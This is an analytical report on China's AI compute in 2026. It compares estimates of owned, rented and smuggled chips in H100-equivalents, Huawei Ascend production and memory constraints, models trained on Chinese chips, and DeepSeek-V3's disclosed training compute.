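The table's range for the total is probably too wide. It almost exactly matches the sum of the four low ends, about 1.75 million, and the sum of the four high ends, 4.8 million. The total would reach those extremes only if all four estimates were too high or all four were too low. The 36% figure for the rented share is also uncertain. Even if the other three medians are right, the range for rented chips allows a share from 25% to 50%.

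One of Zakaria's readers pointed to a Chinese government speech that provides a rough check on his estimate of the chips in China. According to the speech, China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines one H100e as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the official figure would equal about 800,000 H100e if it counts 8-bit operations. If it counts 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs half as fast, it would equal about 1.6 million. Zakaria's medians for the chips held in China add up to 1.8 million. The official figure therefore supports the general size of his estimate for chips in the country, but it can't be used to check the rentals.

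### Where the rented figure comes from

Zakaria estimated the rented compute with a Monte Carlo simulation, which adds up uncertain quantities. He gave each project or group of data centres a range of possible sizes. INF Tech's range, for example, is narrow because its chip count is known. The computer picks a random size from each range and adds up the sizes. It repeats this 200,000 times, according to Zakaria's description of the method. The median is the middle total, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and highest 5% of the totals.

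Some rentals never become public, so the simulation also multiplies the total by a factor for undiscovered ones. For example, if the sizes in one round added up to 700,000 H100e and the factor was 1.5, that round's result would be 1,050,000 H100e. This factor is the weakest part of the estimate because no data can show how much capacity everyone has missed. The simulation works out what Zakaria's assumptions imply together, but it can't make them more reliable.

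One discovery can change these estimates considerably. Zakaria used the same method to estimate smuggling in 2025, and his median was 240,000 H100e until news broke that Supermicro executives had allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. He then raised the lower end of his range, which increased the median by 30% to 312,000.

Press reports are little help in checking the rented figure. The named deals outside Johor with reported chip counts would total only about 155,000 H100e even if all went ahead. Most of the million must therefore be in Johor or in rentals whose size nobody has reported.

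### A count from the work that chips do

ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino instead estimated the total from how much compute China's AI workloads need. He and Zakaria compared results only after both had finished, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e.

Corvino began with inference, estimating that chatbots, recommendation systems, video generation, surveillance and similar uses would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Businesses that connect their own software to AI models account for the largest share, at 50,000. About 300 million casual users need only around 1,000, because each sends a few short questions a day. He is least confident about the 45,000 he allowed for surveillance, military and industrial systems. Chips that serve users are partly idle at night, and some capacity must be kept spare for busy periods, so he assumed they work at 55% of capacity. At that rate, the work requires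 431,000 installed H100e.

For training, he started from the 2.79 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. He raised this by half because he thinks Chinese developers have an incentive to understate their compute. He then assumed several large training runs a year at each of five big companies, smaller programmes at 15 other organisations, and extra compute for experiments and failed runs. The total was 298 million H100e-hours a year. He also assumed that a training cluster runs for four months a year at 80% of capacity, which is equivalent to 2,336 hours at full capacity. Dividing 298 million by 2,336 gives a training pool of about 128,000 H100e.

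Inference and training together need at least 558,000 installed H100e. Corvino assumed that only 20% of China's whole stock is in use at any moment, which implies a stock of 2.8 million H100e (558,000 divided by 0.2).

The match with Zakaria's total depends on that 20%, which Corvino took from conversations and from the range that others commonly propose. He considers 10% to 30% plausible. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. Almost any supply estimate in Zakaria's range would have agreed with some plausible value, so the match at 2.8 million is weak confirmation. Corvino's figure of about 186,000 H100e per percentage point is an average over the whole range. Going from 10% to 11% lowers the total by about half a million.

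The calculation also appears to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, and he counts training hardware between runs as idle. But the 558,000 already includes idle chips, because he allowed for quiet periods in inference and for eight months without training. The chips at work would number about 271,000, with 237,000 for inference and about 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over a whole year). Dividing 271,000 by 0.2 gives a stock of about 1.4 million, half of his figure. A stock of 2.8 million would mean that fewer than 10% of China's chips were in use.

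The 20% could instead be the share of chips in regular service, with the other 80% in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. That reading avoids the double counting, but it is hard to reconcile with the prices that Chinese buyers pay. A rack of Nvidia B300s that costs about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Companies would be unlikely to pay so much if four-fifths of the country's chips were not in use. However, the shortage may be limited to the best chips, while weaker ones sit unused. Corvino himself thinks China may have plenty of compute for inference but too few good chips for training.

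The two totals may also measure different things. Corvino calls his the "total Chinese AI chip stock" and applies the 20% to every chip China has purchased. Zakaria's 2.8 million includes more than a million H100e that Chinese companies only rent. If Corvino's figure covers only chips China owns, he should have compared it with Zakaria's 1.8 million, and the two counts disagree.

### Smuggled chips

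The estimate for smuggling affects the rented share directly, since every extra smuggled chip makes the total larger.

Later estimates build on *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from under 20,000 to almost 800,000. Zakaria adopted the median and counted each chip as one H100e. But Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the chips were older A100s, which would reduce the total to roughly 103,000 H100e.

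The newest detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is higher. It puts the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two separate calculations of the amount smuggled.

One estimate of smuggling counts chips as they leave the legal supply chain. Epoch AI collected 12 cases from indictments and press reports, totaling about 282,000 H100e. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, and its median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

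The other calculation covers the grey market inside China, where reselling the chips is legal. It multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each handles in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers that arrange their own imports. For 2024 the model assumes 38 to 150 vendors, most handling about 200 to 12,000 chips each. These wide ranges produce a median estimate of 700,000 chips, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

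Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (111,000 H100e) account for almost 90% of the compute in the 12 cases. The Megaspeed figure is based on missing chips. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia recorded about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. An analyst could easily count these chips twice by assuming that Chinese customers rent everything Megaspeed bought and separately counting the missing chips as smuggled.

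Epoch AI notes that its median lies well within the intervals of the earlier estimates, and that their medians lie well within its own interval. But the estimates share much of their method. Zakaria's 2024 figure comes from CNAS, and Epoch AI modelled its grey-market calculation on CNAS's approach.

The Malaysian trade data mentioned earlier also provide independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the missing $3.2 billion paid for the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100e through Malaysia alone. That fits both ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's medians and makes the lowest estimates harder to believe.

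Using Epoch AI's 660,000 in Zakaria's count raises the total to about 3.1 million H100e. The rented share falls from 36% to 34%, and American chips held in China become the largest of the three parts, at 37%. These shares are approximate, partly because medians of lopsided distributions do not add up exactly. For example, Epoch AI's medians for 2024 and 2025 add up to 639,000, but its median for the two years together is about 660,000.

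### A floor and a ceiling for rentals

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that Chinese companies could be renting as few as 670,000 H100e or as many as about 9 million.

To calculate the ceiling, King started from the roughly 20 million H100e that the leading chip companies sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. She removed sales to China and to companies that do not rent out compute, which left 16 million, and then the data centres set aside for American frontier developers, which left about 11 million. After sorting through the remaining buyers, whom Epoch AI groups together as "Other", she concluded that about 9 million were available for rent. The ceiling rules out very little, because Chinese companies would have to rent every one of those chips to reach it.

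The floor comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the real figure is probably close to it, if the reports are accurate. But the floor may not be a true minimum, because reported deals often concern chips that are not yet running. For example, a count of reported deals in October 2026 would have included Oracle's plan to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years, but Oracle cancelled it in early November, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

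### Why the percentages do not match

King writes that rented chips could be raising China's compute by more than 60%, and that Zakaria's higher estimate would mean an increase of at least 80%. Zakaria's own figures give a smaller increase. He counted 1,026,000 rented H100 equivalents and 1.8 million held in China, so renting adds 56%. King's estimate of 670,000 rented would add 37% to the same 1.8 million.

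The difference comes from the starting figure used to measure the increase. Both of King's percentages fit a starting figure of about 1.1 million H100e. That is close to the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate includes chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei but not smuggled ones. Zakaria's figures for legal imports and Huawei chips add up to almost the same amount, 1.16 million. The rest of his 1.8 million is about 450,000 smuggled H100e and 200,000 from smaller Chinese designers.

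King's "over 60%" compares rented chips with owned chips, while Zakaria's median of 36% is the rented share of the total. If rented chips add 60% to what a country owns, they make up 37.5% of the new total, so King's floor and Zakaria's median imply similar rented shares.

Several other widely quoted figures leave out rented compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that China hosted 15% of the computing power in its database of AI supercomputers, but cautioned that a machine's location does not establish who uses it. Epoch AI later used customs records to estimate that about 10% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 had ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. The figures of 5%, 10% and 15% differ because they measure, respectively, ownership, the destination of new chips, and the location of large machines. A Malaysian data centre rented entirely to ByteDance would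 not count towards China's share in any of them.

### Yearly purchases

Forecasts of how many chips China will acquire in a year are easily confused with estimates of its total stock. In one forecast, China acquires a median of about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. That median is about 740,000 H100e if each B300-equivalent counts as 2.3 H100e, the export-rule figure for a B200, or 800,000 with the factor of 2.5 that Zakaria used for a B200. The forecast covers only one year, so it does not conflict with a stock of 1.8 million.

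The forecast left out rented chips because China does not own them. But it projected that the largest ByteDance-Oracle cluster in Southeast Asia would reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. That cluster alone would have more than three-quarters as much compute as all the chips China was forecast to acquire that year, although it took more than a year to build. At 2.3 H100e per B300-equivalent, it would come to 575,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's October figure of 584,000 for DayOne's Nusajaya campus, which may well be the same site.

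Counting chips without converting them to H100e can mislead even more. Tom's Hardware reports that China's supply of domestic chips in 2026 will be up to 3.5 million, about a million of them made overseas. Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon account for 2.9 million of the 3.5 million. At the conversion rates in Zakaria's count, their chips amount to between 750,000 and 1.5 million H100e, depending mainly on which of its chips Huawei makes.

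### The newest counts

Two counts from autumn 2026 give a lower rented share than Zakaria did, but not a lower number of rented chips.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that China had access to a total of 4.6 million H100e, of which about 1 million (22%) was remote, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Before the new American rule, the institute expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million (32%) remote. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* gives the institute's figures for the remote share as a quarter at the end of 2026 and a third at the end of 2027.

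In November, ChinaTalk replaced its April estimate with a new model, in which remote access supplies roughly a fifth of China's compute. It now estimates that the rented chips in large clusters amount to about 1.2 million H100e. If these are a fifth of the total, China has access to about 6 million H100e, more than twice the April figure. The rented share fell because the estimate for the rest of China's compute grew much faster than the estimate for rented chips.

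| Estimate | Rented, H100e | Total, H100e | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.0 million | 2.8 million | 36% |
| King, May 2026, reported deals | 670,000 | About 1.8 million, without smuggled chips | About 38% |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | 1.0 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About 6 million | About 20% |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |

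Chips that China acquired in 2026 explain only part of this growth. The new total implies that China holds about 4.8 million H100e at home, 3 million more than in April. The domestic chips in the Tom's Hardware figures would supply perhaps half of that increase by the end of the year. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, which Zakaria's count did not cover. The United States has also approved shipments of nearly 900,000 AI chips, but Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* raises the question of whether they reached China. The remaining difference probably comes from changes in the estimation model.

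The November figures also suggest that Zakaria's rented million is closer to what was running in the autumn of 2026 than in April. ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100e added between January and October at sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese. Subtracting that from 1.2 million leaves around 500,000 in January. The Nusajaya campus, one of the largest, added nothing between January and April. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Zakaria also included rentals in America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia.

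Estimates based on electrical power suggest a somewhat larger rented pool than the chip counts do. Before the November rule, SemiAnalysis predicted that overseas leasing by China's big cloud companies would double to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, which implies about 2 gigawatts now. Nusajaya had about 680 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2024 and 1,235 in October 2026, after newer chips arrived. At those rates, 2 gigawatts would support between 1.4 and 2.5 million H100e. But some of the leased power may be for ordinary servers or halls that are still empty, so this is weak evidence that the chip counts are too low.

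### Compute that could train a leading model

Frontier training needs thousands of fast chips in one place, but a share of all compute counts each unit of computing power equally, even if it comes from old chips in small server rooms. When ChinaTalk counted only compute that could train the most advanced models, in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the rented share rose from a fifth to a third. At that share, the 1.2 million rented H100e would be part of a total of about 3.6 million.

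Individual sites show why the share rises. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, whose Huawei chips amount to 123,000 H100e. Huawei's own site in the same region has 81,000, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Nusajaya has almost three times as much compute as the two combined but uses only about a fifth more power. Hindustan Times reports that China has also built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, including Blackwells, though industry insiders say these fall far short of the demand for training.

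Whether the rented share is a fifth or a third noticeably changes the possible effect of losing those chips. In the earlier illustration, losing a fifth of its compute set a developer back by about two and a half months. Losing a third would set it back by almost four and a half.

Most of the rented total depends on a few sites and on assumptions about who uses them. Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne runs the two largest and receives 69% of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. If compute at Nusajaya were divided in the same proportion as revenue, ByteDance would have about 400,000 of the 584,000 H100e there. Revenue is a rough guide because customers may pay different prices and use different chips.

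A cluster that could train a leading model is not necessarily used to train one. Corvino's estimate for all AI training in China was a pool of 128,000 H100e, which is less than a ninth of the rented clusters' capacity and only slightly larger than the 116,000 H800s that China bought legally in 2023. His estimate is probably too low for late 2026, because he based it on a model released in December 2024 and Chinese developers have since trained much larger ones. But even if training now takes five times as much compute, it would occupy only about half of the rented clusters, or less than a fifth of all the compute that ChinaTalk considers suitable for training.

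## Chinese-made chips: output, memory and use in training

Chips designed in China made up about a third of the country's compute in ChinaTalk's April count. If developers could train leading models on them, they would have much less reason to rent chips abroad. Most of this compute comes from Huawei's Ascend chips, so whether domestic chips could reduce the need for renting depends on how many Ascends Huawei can make and what they can do.

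### The case for domestic chips

Huawei's output has grown quickly. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put its shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and forecast 805,000 for 2025. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million for 2026. Huawei's head, Eric Xu, claimed in October that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

The Chinese state supports the chip industry with money and with pressure on buyers. A national investment fund put about $2 billion into CXMT, the country's largest maker of computer memory. Beijing resisted purchases of Nvidia's H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to 80,000 Hours. By June, Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, were set to dominate the domestic market for AI servers (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). Xu concedes that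 Chinese chips are slower than imported ones but argues that buyers can count on getting them.

The software is improving too. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, handles parallel work the same way as Nvidia's CUDA platform, which should make it easier to move CUDA code to Ascends. DeepSeek released a set of tools in the autumn to help other developers use Ascends. Epoch AI thinks this progress could reinforce itself, because developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips run more work on Ascends, find the faults, and help Huawei fix them.

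The best evidence that Chinese chips can be used to train large models is LongCat-2.0, which the food delivery company Meituan released on 30 June 2026. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Meituan said it had trained it entirely on Chinese chips.

Xu's sales comparison is the weakest part of this case. Nvidia was shipping only small batches of H200s to China, worth less than 1% of its data centre revenue, and sales figures leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent or smuggle. Xu also admitted that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand in China.

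### Making the dies

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a base layer that connects them. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, has two logic dies and eight memory stacks. A shortage of either part limits chip production, as do assembly failures.

Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of its logic dies from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, in violation of American export controls. According to Epoch AI, it bought about $500 million of wafers through a front company, Sophgo. A 910C needs two dies and the older 910B needs one, so the Ascends that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 and 2025 contain roughly two million dies. Even if 30% of packages had failed in assembly, the TSMC dies would have been about enough for all of these Ascends. Much of the early growth in "domestic" chips is therefore weak evidence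 of what Chinese factories could make.

Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out around mid-2026. They thought SMIC, China's leading foundry, would be able to make enough by then. They estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and that a small part of this capacity would supply more than a million dies.

SMIC's difficulty is yield, the share of dies that work. A single defect can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, the same density of defects leaves only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres. At that density, about 18% of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35% of the Ascend 950's dies, which measure about 400 square millimetres. A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so it would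 produce more than three times as many good ones. The 70% figure is illustrative, but the comparison shows why Huawei chose smaller dies for a chip that depends on SMIC.

Huawei's compute has grown more slowly than its chip count because the smaller dies provide less compute per chip. A 910C counts as about 0.77 H100e and a 950 as only about 0.5. Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million Ascends of 2026 into 880,000 H100e. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, the 805,000 chips of 2025 came to about 550,000 H100e. The number of chips therefore rose by almost 90%, while compute rose by about 60%.

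Other Chinese chips are weaker still. ChinaTalk credits Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, with 470,000 chips, which amount to about 70,000 H100e.

### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies, and few companies can make it. China got most of its supply from South Korea before the United States announced restrictions on sales on 2 December 2024, with full compliance required by 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million of China's total stock of 13 million HBM stacks between those dates.

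The effect on chip output is simple to calculate. If each 910C needs eight stacks and 70% of packages survive assembly, then

chips = stacks ÷ 8 × 0.7.

Seven million stacks would allow about 610,000 chips, and two million would allow 175,000.

Two forecasts estimate how much high-bandwidth memory Chinese factories would produce in 2026. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* gave the higher one, expecting 7 million "dies", enough for about 600,000 AI chips. That chip count is possible only if "dies" means complete stacks. Seven million single memory dies, stacked eight high, would make 875,000 stacks, enough for fewer than 80,000 chips after packaging losses. Patel and colleagues gave the lower forecast of two million stacks, which they thought would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, apparently without allowing for packaging failures.

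Patel and colleagues concluded that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's estimate is 50% above that limit, mainly because Huawei found a way to use less HBM. It split the Ascend 950 into two versions. The 950DT has HBM, while the 950PR probably has slower memory, similar to that in phones and laptops, which CXMT can make in quantity. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but judged it unsuitable for leading models.

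The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output by memory type. The H100e figures were calculated with the conversion rates above and add up to slightly less than Epoch AI's total.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
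| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

This estimate is the source of the widely repeated figure, cited by 80,000 Hours, that Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year. That share is correct only for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), since 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 chips use slower memory that may well be Chinese too, which would raise the share with Chinese memory to about two-thirds. Foreign HBM went into about a third of the chips, which supply more than 40% of the compute.

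Even the 16% may be too high. In November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT had reached only "risk production" of HBM3E, an early run before a process is fully qualified. Huawei says both versions of the 950 use HBM it designed, but does not name the manufacturer. If CXMT made less than Epoch AI assumed, Huawei either produced fewer 950DTs or smuggled more of the memory.

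Prices also suggest a shortage. Huawei raised the quoted price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). Chinese chipmakers buy HBM on the grey market at several times the price foreign buyers pay. Even the price of the 910C, now an old chip, rose from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000 during the year.

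### Why a chip can serve users well and train badly

A company that serves a model to users runs many copies, each on a separate group of chips, so if one group fails, the company sends that group's users to another. In a training run, all the chips depend on one another, so the slowest chip or link holds up the rest. A failure can stop the whole run until engineers replace the part and restart from the last saved version of the model.

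Chip failures are routine in large clusters. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a group of 64 chips serving users would have a failure about once a month, while a cluster of 50,000 would have one every 53 minutes.

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips, each of which can exchange 400 gigabytes a second with the others. Nvidia's comparable Blackwell system joins 72 chips at 900 gigabytes a second each. Huawei's next system, planned for the end of 2026, joins 8,192 chips at a nominal 1,000 gigabytes a second each. Epoch AI cautions that this is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. Data for a distant chip has to cross shared links that may be congested, and Huawei has not published measurements of how much gets through.

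Software causes trouble even in inference. Developers commonly serve models with a program called vLLM, and on Ascends they need a separate version that rewrites large parts of it. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) finds that this version has only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, and that which ones it has varies from release to release. A company that serves finished models has to solve such problems only once per model, but researchers developing a new one keep changing its design, and each change may need code that Huawei's software lacks.

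The clearest case is DeepSeek's attempt to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a training run on them. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

Claims that a model "runs on" Chinese chips often refer only to inference. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, used domestic chips only for inference, according to *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026). CNA's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports the same of Zhipu's flagship models and adds that most Chinese models are thought to have been trained on Nvidia chips. DePue found traces of Nvidia's Hopper chips in a recent Zhipu model, which is consistent with CNA's report.

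Zhipu has trained one notable model entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, the image generator GLM-Image, released in January 2026, according to eWEEK's *China’s Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* (2026). The company is better known for its language models.

Research groups have also used Ascends for training. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model that interprets and generates images, which its developers trained and served entirely on Ascends. They had to rebuild several parts of their code, including the part that sends each piece of data to the right section of the model, because the Nvidia versions would not run. *OSUM-Pangu* (2026) presents a speech model built on Huawei's openPangu that runs on Ascends. It also cites Huawei's 2025 report on Pangu Ultra, a large language model for the same chips.

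Other projects start from a model that someone else has pretrained. A group that includes Huawei post-trained all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which appears to be the technical report on this work, also describes further pretraining of the smaller V4-Flash on texts about operations research. This is large-scale training, but DeepSeek had already done the most expensive part, and DePue's analysis indicates that it began that part on Nvidia Blackwells.

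| Model | Type | Work on Chinese chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | Language | Full training and inference | Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* |
| Pangu Ultra | Language | Training | Huawei's technical report |
| GLM-Image | Images | Full training | eWEEK |
| Intern Lumina U2 | Images and text | Full training and inference | *Intern Lumina U2* |
| DeepSeek V4, adapted versions | Language | Post-training, some further pretraining | *SLAI T-Rex* |
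| DeepSeek V4-Pro, original | Language | Inference only | Shen |

LongCat-2.0 is the only model in the table that is both close to the frontier and pretrained on Chinese chips by a company that does not sell them. Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens (pieces of text) and reports that it never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. CNA and The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* attribute to the company a figure of 50,000 chips used in training. The run took more than a month, according to Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's own account. These figures are consistent with the "millions" of chip-days Meituan reports, since 50,000 chips would reach two million chip-days in 40 days.

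Meituan has not named the chipmaker, but it thanked Huawei for its communication software. It also linked its machines in groups of up to 48, which would make 384 chips if each machine held eight, the same number as in Huawei's CloudMatrix. The common guess that Meituan used Huawei's Ascend 910C chips is therefore a good one.

How well did the chips perform? A standard rule estimates training compute as six operations for each token and each parameter in use. LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion of its parameters at a time, so the total is

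6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

Ten thousand H100s working at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed could do this in 30 days. Meituan needed five times as many chips for at least as long. If those chips were 910Cs, they counted as about 38,000 H100e but did the work of at most 10,000 H100s. The comparison is rough, because the rule leaves out some of the work of training on very long documents and Meituan may not have used every chip throughout. But it suggests that H100e counts considerably overstate what Ascends contribute to training.

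The model is good. Meituan reports a score of 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It scored several points below both models on a test of difficult science questions. Meituan considers it comparable to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in February. By that assessment, it was about four months behind when it was released, which is within the usual range for the best Chinese models.

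LongCat-2.0 therefore shows that a competitive model can be pretrained on Chinese chips. But it came out in June 2026, after Meituan had spent about three years learning to use them, so it cannot help explain DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Meituan's statement also covers only the chips used for the training run and for running the finished model, not those its researchers used for earlier experiments.

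### Freeing Nvidia chips for training

Domestic chips can contribute to a leading model even if they aren't used to train it. If a company switches to Ascend chips to serve its users, it can train models on the Nvidia chips that used to serve them.

Corvino estimated that inference needs 431,000 installed H100e in China and training only 128,000. Moving a third of the inference to domestic chips would free about 144,000 H100e, more than his estimate for all training.

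Ascends are also better suited to inference than their H100e count suggests, because inference depends heavily on memory speed. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, mainly for inference, according to TrendForce. They would equal about 81,000 H100s in arithmetic and about 190,000 in memory bandwidth. The arithmetic figure is roughly the size of the cluster that ByteDance planned with Aolani in Malaysia. The order would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

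ByteDance is another large buyer. Huawei is its biggest Chinese supplier of AI chips, followed by Cambricon and then Iluvatar CoreX, which has doubled its deliveries to 100,000 chips this year. If those chips are similar to the Iluvatar chips in ChinaTalk's count, they amount to only about 18,000 H100e.

How much a company gains depends on which chips it frees for training. Many of the Nvidia chips that serve Chinese users are H20s, which are too slow at arithmetic to add much to pretraining but could still help with reinforcement learning. Freeing H800s or smuggled Blackwells helps much more, if enough of them are in one place.

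Domestic chips are also unlikely to free up much of the computing power rented overseas. China's limits on exporting personal data already push companies to serve Chinese users from inside the country, so an Ascend chip used for this mostly replaces an American chip that is also in China. A company like ByteDance uses Ascend chips to serve users at home and rented Nvidia chips abroad to train its next model.

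The substitution is also recent. Patel and colleagues found in September 2025 that DeepSeek still served most of its output on Western hardware, and Huawei did not plan to sell the 950DT until the last quarter of 2026. Running inference on Chinese chips may have helped with 2026 models, but it can't have helped much with V3 and R1.

### Why 2027 matters

Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group calls 2027 "a critical year", according to VOA. He expects it to show whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs with performance close to that of leading Western developers. He thinks this depends on how reliably Huawei's systems run and how much compute developers can still get from the Nvidia chips they have. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on data centres abroad than other developers, he says, so the November restrictions on renting give them the most reason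 to try training on Chinese systems.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026. To replace it, the Chinese memory maker CXMT would have to expand very fast. SemiAnalysis projects that it will raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. If capacity grows evenly, chips finished in 2027 will use more than three times as many HBM wafers as those finished in 2026, though Huawei will have to share the wafers with more competitors.

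China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, but that need not stop this expansion. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* points out that the American company Micron made several generations of memory without them by etching fine patterns in repeated steps, and that CXMT can probably do the same. Turning the wafers into reliable stacks is the more immediate problem.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the real benchmark from now on will be how well Chinese models perform when trained entirely on domestic chips. He expects the gap with the United States to widen in the near term, and he expects developers that have already adapted to Chinese hardware to have a head start. The supply of domestic chips will limit all of these developers. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone, the chips it made in all of 2028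 would provide about as much computing power as 1 million Nvidia H100s. Chinese companies already rent more computing power than that in large clusters abroad.

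## What developers disclose about training compute and efficiency

How much rented chips matter depends partly on how much compute a leading model needs. If it needs little, a developer could train it on chips it already holds in China. Chinese developers have published enough about several models to allow estimates of the compute used in the final training runs, but much less about the research that came before those runs.

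### DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million hours

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips. An H800-hour is one chip running for an hour, so the run would have kept the whole cluster busy for about 57 days. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The widely cited cost of $5.576 million is the total hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, so it leaves out salaries.

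DeepSeek says the figure covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments on the design and the data. It would also exclude any failed runs before the final one and, presumably, the training of an internal reasoning model from the R1 series, whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's post-training.

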